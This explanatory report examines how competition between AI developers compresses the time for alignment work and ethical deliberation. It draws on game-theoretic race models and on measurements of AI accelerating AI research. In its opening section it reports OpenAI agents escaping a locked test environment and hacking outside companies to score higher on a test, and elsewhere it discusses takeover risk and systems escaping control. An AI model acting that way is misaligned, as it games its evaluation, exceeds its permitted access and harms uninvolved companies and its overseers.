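# How competition between AI developers affects the time for alignment work and ethical deliberation

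## What a race, a window for alignment work and deferred ethical questions mean

AI companies compete for customers, investors and staff, and each tries to build more capable systems than the others. Many people inside those companies worry that this competition leaves too little time to make the systems reliably do what people intend, or to think through the moral and political choices that come with them. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement that describes every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Whether competition shortens the time available depends on several separate claims, and on what people mean by terms that have more than one sense.

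### Developers, alignment and AI that builds AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Many firms sell products that run on models from a handful of developers, much as hundreds of airlines depend on what the few manufacturers of large jets decide to build. Training these models takes enormous amounts of compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them.

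Alignment work is research and testing meant to make an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. A company that pays sales staff per contract can find them signing up customers who could never pay. Similarly, AI developers train systems by scoring their results, and a system can learn to raise its score without doing what its developers intended. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Alignment work includes training methods that prevent such behaviour, tests that catch it, and interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model.

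Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces better AI systems. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and says the company has not reached that point. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), uses the term more loosely in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to mean AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and describes the process as already under way across the industry. The looser sense is more useful for questions about speed, because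 research can accelerate long before any system works alone.

The takeoff period runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls these end points Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI. In its worked example, they are 1.5 years apart at full speed, though the group is highly uncertain about the figure. The economist Li Gan built a model on that example in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In Gan's model, capability reaches the halfway mark after about 15 months and covers the other half in about three, because compute doubles every six months and each better AI model speeds up the research behind the next.

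The window is the time left for alignment work and deliberation before AI systems become capable enough that mistakes may be irreversible. It differs from the takeoff period. Alignment work can begin years before takeoff, and the window may close before takeoff ends, because a system could cause irreversible damage without outperforming every expert in every field. No one knows when the window will close. As a rough guide to the timescale, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028.

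### What makes a contest a race

A race is a contest that rewards arriving before rivals, so each developer gains by speeding up. In most countries, for example, when two people independently invent the same thing, the patent goes to whoever files first. If both inventors file a month sooner, the same one still wins, because the outcome depends only on the gap between them.

Gan's model puts this into a formula. If one developer finishes the takeoff period *m* months before a rival, its odds of winning the commercial prize against that rival are *e*^(κ*m*) to one, where κ (kappa) sets how much an early arrival counts. At κ = 0, finishing early makes no difference, and when κ is very large, the first to finish is almost certain to win. Gan uses an intermediate value of 0.075 a month, which fits a market in which customers can switch to a later and better model. At that value, a year's lead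 multiplies the odds by about 2.5, so a developer one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time instead of a third. The intensity of the race is an assumption, because Gan chose the κ at which the developers in the model would choose to spend half their compute on research, rather than measuring it.

AI progress can be fast without competition. If one company had a monopoly on AI, its compute would still grow, its models would still speed up its research, and it would have its own reasons to hurry. One of Amodei's reasons, for example, is that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A race can also be slow, as when two teams spend decades on the same proof.

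Imagining that every developer arrives a month later than planned helps tell the two kinds of pressure apart. A company that feared falling behind has lost nothing, since its rivals slipped by the same month, but a patient waiting for a drug has lost a month whoever develops it. A common rule, meaning a limit on speed that binds every developer, would remove the company's kind of pressure, which comes from the race, but not the patient's.

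### Why rivals can end up where neither wants to be

Economists describe the outcome of a race as a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to be careful or fast, and these invented numbers measure how good each outcome is for A and then for B.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
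| A is fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by being fast whether B is careful (4 against 3) or fast (2 against 1). B faces the same payoffs, so both choose speed and end with 2 each. Both would prefer the 3 each would get if both were careful, but neither can bring that about alone. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios called the AI companies' position in its July headline.

The result depends on the numbers. If winning alone with an unsafe system is worth less, so that each 4 drops to 2.5, a developer facing a careful rival does worse by speeding up, and mutual care becomes an equilibrium too. Mutual speed remains an equilibrium because a developer that is careful alone still gets only 1. Which equilibrium the companies reach then depends on what they believe about each other. Calling the situation a race therefore doesn't settle whether the rivals can hold back.

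### Measuring danger by the month

The danger in these arguments is usually a catastrophe that may or may not happen. A hazard rate measures this danger as the rate, per month or year, at which the catastrophe occurs if it has not occurred yet. At a hazard rate of 1 percent a month, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 99 percent over one month and about 89 percent over twelve (0.99 to the twelfth power). The chance of a catastrophe within a year is therefore about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because each month adds risk only if no catastrophe has occurred in the earlier months.

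Hazards from different developers add up. The AI Futures Project suggests, as an example of a legal limit, less than 1 percent existential risk per company per month. Three companies at that limit would together create about a 3 percent risk of catastrophe each month, or about 30 percent over a year. Each company would create a third of the danger, but everyone would face all of it. Gan uses the term "hazard externality" for the part of the danger from one developer's speed that falls on others and that the developer therefore ignores.

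A hazard can also change steeply over time. The AI Futures Project's worked example assumes a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover during a full-speed takeoff. This figure is a judgement made for the sake of argument, not a measurement. In Gan's model, three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months, or about 2 percent a month for the first fifteen months and about 35 percent a month after that. On such a path, when a developer gains an extra month matters far more than it would under a constant hazard.

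### Calendar time, labour and order

"Less time for safety" can refer to three quantities that need not move together.

Calendar time is the number of months before the window closes. Some work takes months regardless of effort. For example, researchers have to wait a year to see how people behave after a year of living with a new system. Edward Hughes, a signatory of *Pacing the Frontier*, makes a similar point in a personal comment. He argues that society's benefit depends on understanding how large numbers of people use advanced AI together, and that this understanding takes time to acquire.

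Labour is the amount of work that people and AI systems can do within those months. It can grow even as the number of months falls. The AI Futures Project considers months late in the takeoff period much more valuable than early ones, partly because smarter AI systems could help with alignment by then. But more labour does not always make up for much of the lost time. Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half rises with the square root of the compute spent on it. Raising safety's share of compute from 5 percent to 100 percent, a twentyfold increase, then makes learning only about 2.7 times as fast. Other assumptions would give different rates, and nobody has yet measured the true rate.

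Order means whether safety knowledge arrives before or after the capability it has to make safe. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, isolates it with a policy called learn-then-replay. A developer first puts all its compute into safety research, then follows the same development path it would have taken at full speed. This delays every milestone by the length of the safety phase but leaves the time between milestones unchanged. Because compute quadruples in a year in the model, a developer that would have used half its compute to follow the path on time needs only an eighth if it starts a year late, and it can spend much of the remainder on further safety work. Safety knowledge can therefore arrive first even in a quick takeoff. A slow takeoff in which nobody learns anything about safety gains calendar time but only prolongs the exposure to dangerous systems.

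### Two ways to put off an ethical question

AI development raises questions that engineering cannot settle, such as whose values a system should follow when people disagree, or whether it could have interests of its own. Postponing these questions may be wise or careless, depending on what happens in the meantime.

Keeping a question open means postponing a decision so that it can be made later with better understanding, as when a patient delays an optional operation to get a second opinion. Leaving a question unexamined means postponing the thinking while the decision is made anyway, by default. If a family never discusses whether an ailing parent would want resuscitation, an ambulance crew may settle the matter by following its standard procedure. The two look alike from outside because people say "not yet" in both cases.

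Deferring an ethical question in AI often does not leave it open. A developer that trains a model to answer questions about assisted dying has to reward some answers over others. If nobody at the company thinks about which to reward, the model's answers will depend on the training data and the habits of the people who grade them. The developer can correct this later as long as the choice stays reversible. After lock-in, when a choice of values or institutions can no longer practically be reversed, an unexamined default becomes permanent. Even developers who defer a question to think it through could unintentionally end up with such a default, if a race forces them to decide before they finish. Amodei argues for going slower because society should have a say in how people use the technology, and public deliberation takes time.

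### The claim as a chain

The worry about competition combines three claims: rivalry speeds up development, faster development shortens the window, and a short window reduces alignment work and ethical deliberation. Any one of these claims can be false while the other two are true.

Rivalry may speed up AI development only a little. Developers who want cures or revenue sooner would hurry even without competitors, and if the benefits hardly depend on who gets there first, a rival's progress is no reason to rush. But some people cite rivalry as their reason for hurrying. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Such statements are good evidence of how officials justify speed, but weaker evidence of how much slower they would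 go without a rival.

Faster research may also fail to shorten the window much if obstacles such as a shortage of data hold capabilities back. The evidence on this has shifted within months. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, reported that Anthropic's own benchmarks showed a steeper trend with its recent Mythos models, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. In November the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone multiplies the pace by about 1.7. METR's estimate strongly supports the claim that AI speeds up AI research, but it covers only one company. Salvaggio also points out that Anthropic commissioned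 METR's report and redacted the evidence METR found most useful.

A short window does not necessarily crowd out alignment work or ethical deliberation. AI labour might do in weeks what once took researchers years, at least for work that does not depend on waiting. Deliberation is harder to speed up, because some of it depends on events such as elections, which faster models do not bring forward. A long window can also be wasted. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of capable agents from models that weak. He supports pacing, the deliberate slowing of capability gains so that safety work can keep up, only now that they can do so.

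As of December 2026, the leading competitors are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini), while Meta and SpaceX (Grok) are in a weaker position. Observers disagree about who is pulling ahead. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, expects a contest between Anthropic and Google, whereas Parekh (2026), in *AI*, considers Anthropic and OpenAI about even. Chinese developers are behind the American companies, but according to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is only four to eight months ahead.

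## Why competing teams trade safety for speed

Real developers choose how much testing to do, partly based on how close their rivals are, whereas the prisoner's dilemma only lets a company be careful or fast. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) treats care as a quantity and calculates how much of it teams keep when they race. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford issued the paper as a report, a journal published it in 2016, and economists who model AI races still build on it.

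### The leader's lead limits its care

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu), with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

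The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of a disaster that leaves every team with a payoff of 0. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to everyone else, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success. A team doesn't care who succeeds if enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1.

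The winner depends only on the order of the scores. If every team lowers its safety level by 0.2, the same team still wins, but the chance of disaster rises by 20 percentage points. No team can then return to its earlier safety level alone without risking its place in the order.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader, A, is ahead of the laggard, B, by *d*. If A chooses safety level *s*, B has two options. It can stay behind, in which case A succeeds with probability *s* and B gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Or it can overtake, which requires B to be less careful than A by slightly more than *d*. B's chance of success, and therefore its payoff, would then be just under *s* − *d*. Overtaking pays if

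*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

A therefore chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, its lead divided by enmity, or total safety if the lead is larger than the enmity. B would overtake A if A were more careful, while being less careful would expose A to more danger without improving its position. *Racing to the precipice* gives the same result, because at that safety level the second team's gain from winning no longer makes up for the extra risk.

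If A has a lead of 0.3 and enmity is 1, A chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving the enmity to 0.5, with both teams' capabilities unchanged, doubles A's safety level to 0.6 and lowers the chance of disaster to 40 percent. B then gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by staying behind and at most 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 by overtaking, so it has no reason to overtake.

The derivation doesn't settle how careful B is. B loses whatever it does, so the rules don't stop it from choosing a very low safety level, and A would then have to lower its own to stay ahead. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) settles this by adding luck, so that the higher score usually but not always wins. This version has a single equilibrium. As the role of luck shrinks, the leader's safety level approaches *d*/*e* and the laggard's approaches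 (1 − *e*) times that, which is 0.3 in the second example. A laggard that never builds anything can therefore still determine how careful the leader is.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also consider a case in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If *n* teams all choose the same safety level *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its level by a small amount *x* raises its chance of winning by *x*/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *es* to the team. But if it would have won anyway, lowering safety only raises its AI's chance of failing by *x*, which reduces its average payoff by *x*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*).

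In the other case, each team knows only its own capability. It chooses a safety level of *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), so the weakest teams take the greatest risks. A weak team wins only when all the others are even weaker, which reduces the danger.

The maximum capability, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Giving up all precautions gains a team 1 point, whereas skill can be worth up to μ points. When μ is close to 0, every team abandons its precautions. At μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

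| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never makes the race safer, and in this table adding teams doesn't either. More information also increases the danger in the table, which the authors found surprising. A team that knows it is just behind can work out exactly how much risk would put it ahead, while one that doesn't know its position has little idea whether cutting corners would change the result.

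The effect of information is the least reliable of these results. Even in the original model, it can reverse when enmity and μ are both low. With two teams, enmity of 0.1 and μ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 70 percent if each team knows only its own capability. It falls to about 19 percent if each also knows the other's, because a lead of 0.1 is then enough for total safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the result also depends on assuming that the team with the higher score always wins. If luck plays a larger part, mutual knowledge becomes safer than private knowledge. In the example they plot, this happens when a team with a performance lead of 0.1 wins less than about 65 percent of the time. Teams that learn they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the danger from teams that learn they are close. To illustrate the effect of ignorance, they cite Einstein, who said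 in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

AI developers fall somewhere between these cases because they can test a rival's released systems but have to guess at those still in training. In both Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's models, a close race is dangerous when the teams know it is close, but the two models don't support a general rule that secrecy is safer.

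### More competitors

When teams know each other's capabilities, adding teams makes the race more dangerous because it narrows the gap between the best two. That gap averages μ/(*n* + 1), so it is a third of μ with two teams and a sixth with five. *Racing to the precipice* describes one exception, which occurs when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. More teams then make the race safer, because the best of many teams is rarely weak enough to take risks. At μ = 5 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent.

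Armstrong's model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. This fits a danger that begins when a team finishes, but harm can come earlier, as when OpenAI's agents hacked into outside companies during a test. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the loser's precautions also affect the risk, and both teams are less careful because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. Suppose neither team knows its own or the other's capability, μ and enmity are both 1, and luck plays no part. Each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 if only the winner's precautions count, but 0.25 if both teams' precautions count equally, which raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 75 percent.

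Adding a team to these models also adds its talent and money to the race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) separate the effect of more competitors from the effect of more resources. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of intellectual tasks. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely if it does. They find that when the same total resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

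A much simpler model than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose a firm's chance of winning is its share of all the resources spent on speed, and its AGI is safe with a probability equal to the fraction of its own resources that it spends on safety. Losing and disaster are both worth 0. In equilibrium, each of two equal firms spends 33 percent of its resources on speed, and each of five spends 44 percent. A firm gains less from going faster when it already accounts for half the industry's spending on speed than when it accounts for a fifth, because it has less left to win from others. The chance of disaster therefore rises from 33 percent with two firms to 44 percent with five, even if the industry's total resources are the same.

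In the same contest, one firm's restraint can spread. If one of the two firms commits to spending only 30 percent on speed, the other does best by cutting its own spending to about 32 percent, and both are better off than before. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, reports a similar result for the full model: if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well. The leader in Armstrong's model can't do this, because a little extra care would make it lose to the team behind it. A company can be the first to slow down if being slightly slower only lowers its chance of winning a little, but not if it loses that chance entirely.

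Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that once the number of firms passes a certain threshold, they race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Suppose the first firm to reach AGI gains 150 unless AGI causes a disaster, which has a 40 percent chance of happening and would cost every firm 100. A firm that stays out while others race loses 40 on average. If two equal firms race, each can expect 0.5 × 0.6 × 150 − 40 = 5. With three firms, each can expect −10, and with five, −22. All five would be better off if nobody built AGI, yet each would rather race and lose 22 than stay out and lose 40. This example keeps the chance of disaster fixed to isolate the effect, but in the full model that chance also rises with the number of firms.

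This may explain how company leaders can warn about AI while spending billions to build it. They could be insincere, but they could also believe that the race is bad for everyone and that leaving it would only hurt their own company. Companies may also support common rules out of self-interest, as Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris, because rules that bind their rivals reduce the pressure to give up safety. The model alone doesn't show which explanation is true of a particular company.

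Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the size of the market. Below the critical size, more resources can lower the risk because firms can spend on both safety and speed. Above it, more resources can raise the risk. A tax on chips could therefore lower the risk in an industry with many firms but raise it in one with few.

Holding the total fixed isolates the effect of dividing an industry, but actual entrants usually bring their own investors. A new AI company may increase spending on both speed and safety, which would mix the effect of added money with the effect of division. The result therefore doesn't show that every new entrant makes AI more dangerous by the same mechanism, or that a merger would undo the damage.

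### Why a larger disaster may deter nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that when a disaster would strike everyone equally, self-interest would not make each company stop trading safety for speed, however bad the disaster.

Tan considers two rivals that are each able to deploy AGI. Deployment costs *I*. With probability π (pi), the AGI is aligned and worth *V*. Otherwise, a disaster costs both rivals *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

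- for the one that deploys first, π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- for the one that follows, −(1 − π)*D*

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a rival compares them. Deploying first is better for the rival whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, no matter how large *D* is.

For example, suppose an AGI has an 80 percent chance of being aligned. An aligned AGI is worth 20 to the team that deploys it first, deploying subtracts 8 from that team's payoff, and a disaster subtracts 100 from every team's. Deploying first is then worth 16 − 20 − 8 = −12 and following is worth −20, so each team prefers to go first. If a disaster subtracts 1,000 instead, the payoffs fall to −192 and −200, but going first is still better by 8.

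In this example, a rival tries to deploy first once AGI is worth more than 10, although deployment is only worthwhile in itself once AGI is worth more than 35. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". A larger disaster makes the region wider. When the disaster costs 1,000, the upper threshold rises to 260 and the lower one stays at 10. (The proposition that states this subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, but the conclusion holds.)

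Rivals who distrust each other's safety have even more reason to hurry. Suppose each believes that its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being aligned and the other's only 70 percent. Going first then appears to reduce the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. That reduction is worth 10 units if a disaster would be a loss of 100, and 100 units if it would be a loss of 1,000. Tan calls this value the "saviour premium". The people most afraid of a disaster therefore have the strongest reason to rush. Two rivals can each think this way about the other, even though they can't both be right. Tan interprets public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of this reasoning.

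The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on what happens when a company waits. In Tan's payoffs, a company that waits becomes the follower because its rival deploys at once, so waiting can't prevent the disaster. In a nuclear standoff, as Tan notes, not attacking can preserve the peace, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

Suppose instead that there is a probability *q* that the rival also holds back, in which case neither deploys and both get 0. In the example, the advantage of going first becomes 8 − 20*q*, so holding back is better if *q* is more than 40 percent. If the loss from a disaster is 1,000, the advantage becomes 8 − 200*q*, and holding back is better if *q* is more than 4 percent. So the prospect of a large disaster does deter companies, as long as each thinks there is some chance that its restraint will make a difference. The larger the disaster, the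 smaller that chance needs to be. Tan's result is the special case in which *q* is 0.

Tan defends that case by distinguishing it from a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the first mover's advantage. In the RAND model, rivals can still decide whether to race, whereas in Tan's the race is already under way. The distinction is fair for the last few days before a deployment that nobody can stop, but it fits poorly with a contest that lasts years, in which companies can see some of what their rivals do and change course.

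It also weakens Tan's claim that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would do little to slow the race unless it changed the payoffs. If a warning shot leads each company to believe that the others are frightened too, it raises *q*, even if the prize and the harm from a disaster stay the same.

All three models are limited because each participant makes one decision and can't respond to what the others do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that Armstrong's model therefore doesn't address how rivals observe each other or coordinate over time, and they show that rivals who can see each other stop may hold back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly objects to treating the contest between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, because racing makes opponents more likely to race. One-shot models leave out this effect because they take the opponent's choice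 as given.

### When second place is worth something

Armstrong's model and Tan's main case both have exactly one winner. In Tan's formula, sharing the value of aligned AGI weakens the incentive to deploy first. If the company that follows gets a quarter of the value instead of nothing, AGI has to be worth 20 rather than 10 before either company wants to deploy first. If the two share the value equally, neither ever has a reason to be first.

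The AI market has not had a single winner so far. A company that comes second this year can still earn a great deal and overtake the leader next year. But if AI speeds up its own development enough, a small lead could become permanent, and companies that expect this will behave as if only one of them can win, even while they share today's market. Their choices depend on the share they expect to get if they arrive late.

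*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a market in which the first company to deploy gets a larger share, but not the whole market. Two companies decide whether to deploy immediately or wait. A company that waits can run its own imperfect tests and watch what happens to a rival that has deployed. The two systems' risks are correlated because they rely on similar methods.

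Competition in this model can produce a race to the bottom, in which both companies deploy although their combined profit would be higher if they waited. This is more likely when being first brings a larger advantage and when the systems are more alike. In some cases each company deploys only if it expects the other to, so the fear of missing out can be enough to cause the race.

Competition can also delay deployment. If one company's deployment reveals whether the technology is safe, each company would like the other to go first. Both may then wait even when deploying would raise their joint profit. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, competing companies go from deploying too early to deploying too little, until nobody deploys early whether they compete or cooperate. "Too little" means too little to maximize the companies' joint profit, so society might still benefit from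 the delay.

This caution depends on a failure being survivable. Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe system, which then does no further harm. A company can learn from a rival's chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but not from a rival's system that has taken over. Their model is therefore a better guide to ordinary product launches than to irreversible mistakes that leave no more time for alignment work.

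### When safety also helps the product

In all the races so far, safety work only slows a team down. But much alignment work also improves products. A coding assistant that deletes files its user wanted to keep is both unsafe and hard to sell, so a company might fix it faster because a rival's assistant doesn't do this. Competition encourages extra precautions as long as the improvement to the product outweighs the delay. It conflicts with safety when the next precaution would take time and customers wouldn't notice it.

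*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies the part of safety that customers do notice. It considers a provider that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer questions. The model's mistakes harm the firms, for example by damaging their reputations. Both the provider and the firms can pay for more training to make mistakes rarer.

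Competition among the firms generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit. A travel agency that makes fewer mistakes has lower costs, which lets it take customers from its rivals. Part of its gain is therefore their loss, so an industry that acted as a single firm would spend less on safety. Because safety helps these firms win customers, the desire to beat a rival makes them more careful, whereas in Armstrong's race it makes teams less careful.

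The provider has weaker incentives to invest in safety. Its safety training helps every firm that uses its AI model, but its fees recover only part of that benefit, so it may spend too little. Because frontier developers are the providers, competition among the thousands of businesses that use their models doesn't guarantee that the developers will invest enough. Tsoy's analysis also covers only lower-impact errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

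According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less market incentive to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, appear late or are hard to trace to their source. Many harms also fall on people who never bought the product. The report's example is AI-generated intimate images made without consent, where the victim is usually not the customer. A catastrophe would affect customers too, but they can't reward a company for avoiding one if they can't tell which company did.

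Making safety cheaper can also relax the trade-off, but the result depends on what exactly becomes cheaper. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an interactive model of the trade-off between safety and performance, describes a breakthrough that shows everyone how to make AI safer, yet the systems companies deploy several years later are just as risky.

Armstrong's model can produce the same outcome. In the race with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. Suppose a breakthrough adds 0.2 to every team's chance of success without slowing anyone down. If the leader kept its safety level at 0.6, its chance of success would be 80 percent, but the laggard would now gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake. In the new equilibrium, the leader's safety level falls to 0.4 and its chance of success is still 60 percent, because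 the teams have used the whole improvement to go faster.

Now suppose the breakthrough halves the time each precaution takes. Unlike the other breakthrough, this one makes recklessness less useful for winning. The laggard gains only half as much speed by cutting corners, so it has to take far more risk to catch up. The leader can then raise its safety level from 0.6 to 1, and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

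Real improvements probably do some of both. Some of the interactive model's results depend on restrictive assumptions, and the complete offset in Armstrong's model depends on everyone knowing exactly how far apart the teams are. Faster safety tests are still more likely to help than an equally large improvement that doesn't shorten testing, because a company under pressure gains less by skipping a test that takes an hour than one that takes a month.

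## How many months a race takes away when AI speeds up AI research

Cutting corners helps a team finish first, but the models of Armstrong, Tan and others don't estimate how much sooner a whole industry finishes because its companies race. In Gan's takeoff model, three racing developers get through the takeoff period in 18 months, but they would take 69 months under a common rule that maximised their joint value. These numbers describe a scenario and depend on how strongly AI speeds up AI research.

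### How the feedback bunches the danger

Gan measures capability on an index that starts at 0 when the takeoff period begins and reaches 1 when it ends. At any moment,

pace of progress = research productivity × √(compute spent on capability research).

The pace of research grows with the square root of compute, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. Installed compute doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every year. Research productivity represents the feedback from better AI models doing more of the research. Gan assumes that the same compute produces progress ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff period as at the start.

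At full speed, these two effects make progress about 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. The first quarter of the capability gain takes about 11 months, the second takes four months, the third two months and the last one month. Some of this acceleration comes from having more chips. Without feedback, an 18-month takeoff period would reach its halfway point after about 11 months instead of 15.

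A three-month safety test could therefore run five times during the first half of the capability gain, but would take up all of the second half. Three quarters of the danger also falls in the second half, because Gan assumes that more capable systems are better at escaping control. If every step in capability were equally dangerous, half the danger would still fall in the last three months.

### What developers have measured

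The tenfold feedback is an assumption about systems that don't exist yet. Some of the most detailed figures for current systems come from Anthropic, which reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

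Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents must still have more than doubled a researcher's total output. Some of Kwa's colleagues dispute the assumptions.

Staff estimates are higher but less reliable. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) judged an earlier Anthropic staff survey to be weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and framing and because people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

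Anthropic's tests suggest that Claude is much better at carrying out research than at choosing what to research. In one test, Claude has to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. The best model sped up the code about 3 times in May 2025 and 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to speed it up 4 times. In another test, researchers found 129 moments when a colleague had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude what it would have done next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the investigation ended, judged Claude's suggestion better than the colleague's choice 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the colleague had made a good choice, it judged Claude's suggestion better only about 20 percent of the time.

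In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of the share of research that AI leads. According to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report published by KSL, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1 percent in March. Claude worked with people on more than 90 percent of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

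Speeding up researchers speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because experiments also need compute. Researchers would have to work about five times as fast for progress to double, according to a guess in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The figure is about eight in the AI Futures Project's model, and a statement by Anthropic implies about forty. If the pace of progress is proportional to a fixed power of researchers' speed, making them four times as fast would multiply the pace by about 1.8 on Redwood's guess, 1.6 in the AI Futures Project's model and 1.3 on the figure implied by Anthropic's statement.

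METR spent 11 weeks trying to measure the pace of AI development at Anthropic. Its researchers studied the company's data on released and unreleased models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. AI companies give METR access to their models, but it doesn't accept payment for its work (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

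Its central estimate, a doubling, is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. The estimate also covers well-specified tasks, which are easier to score than most real work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that outsiders may have missed the acceleration because it only becomes clear when the data include models that Anthropic has not released.

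AI progress can also speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capabilities index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace mostly with the period after that change, so the 2024 speedup can't explain Anthropic's recent one. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. But it thinks factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025.

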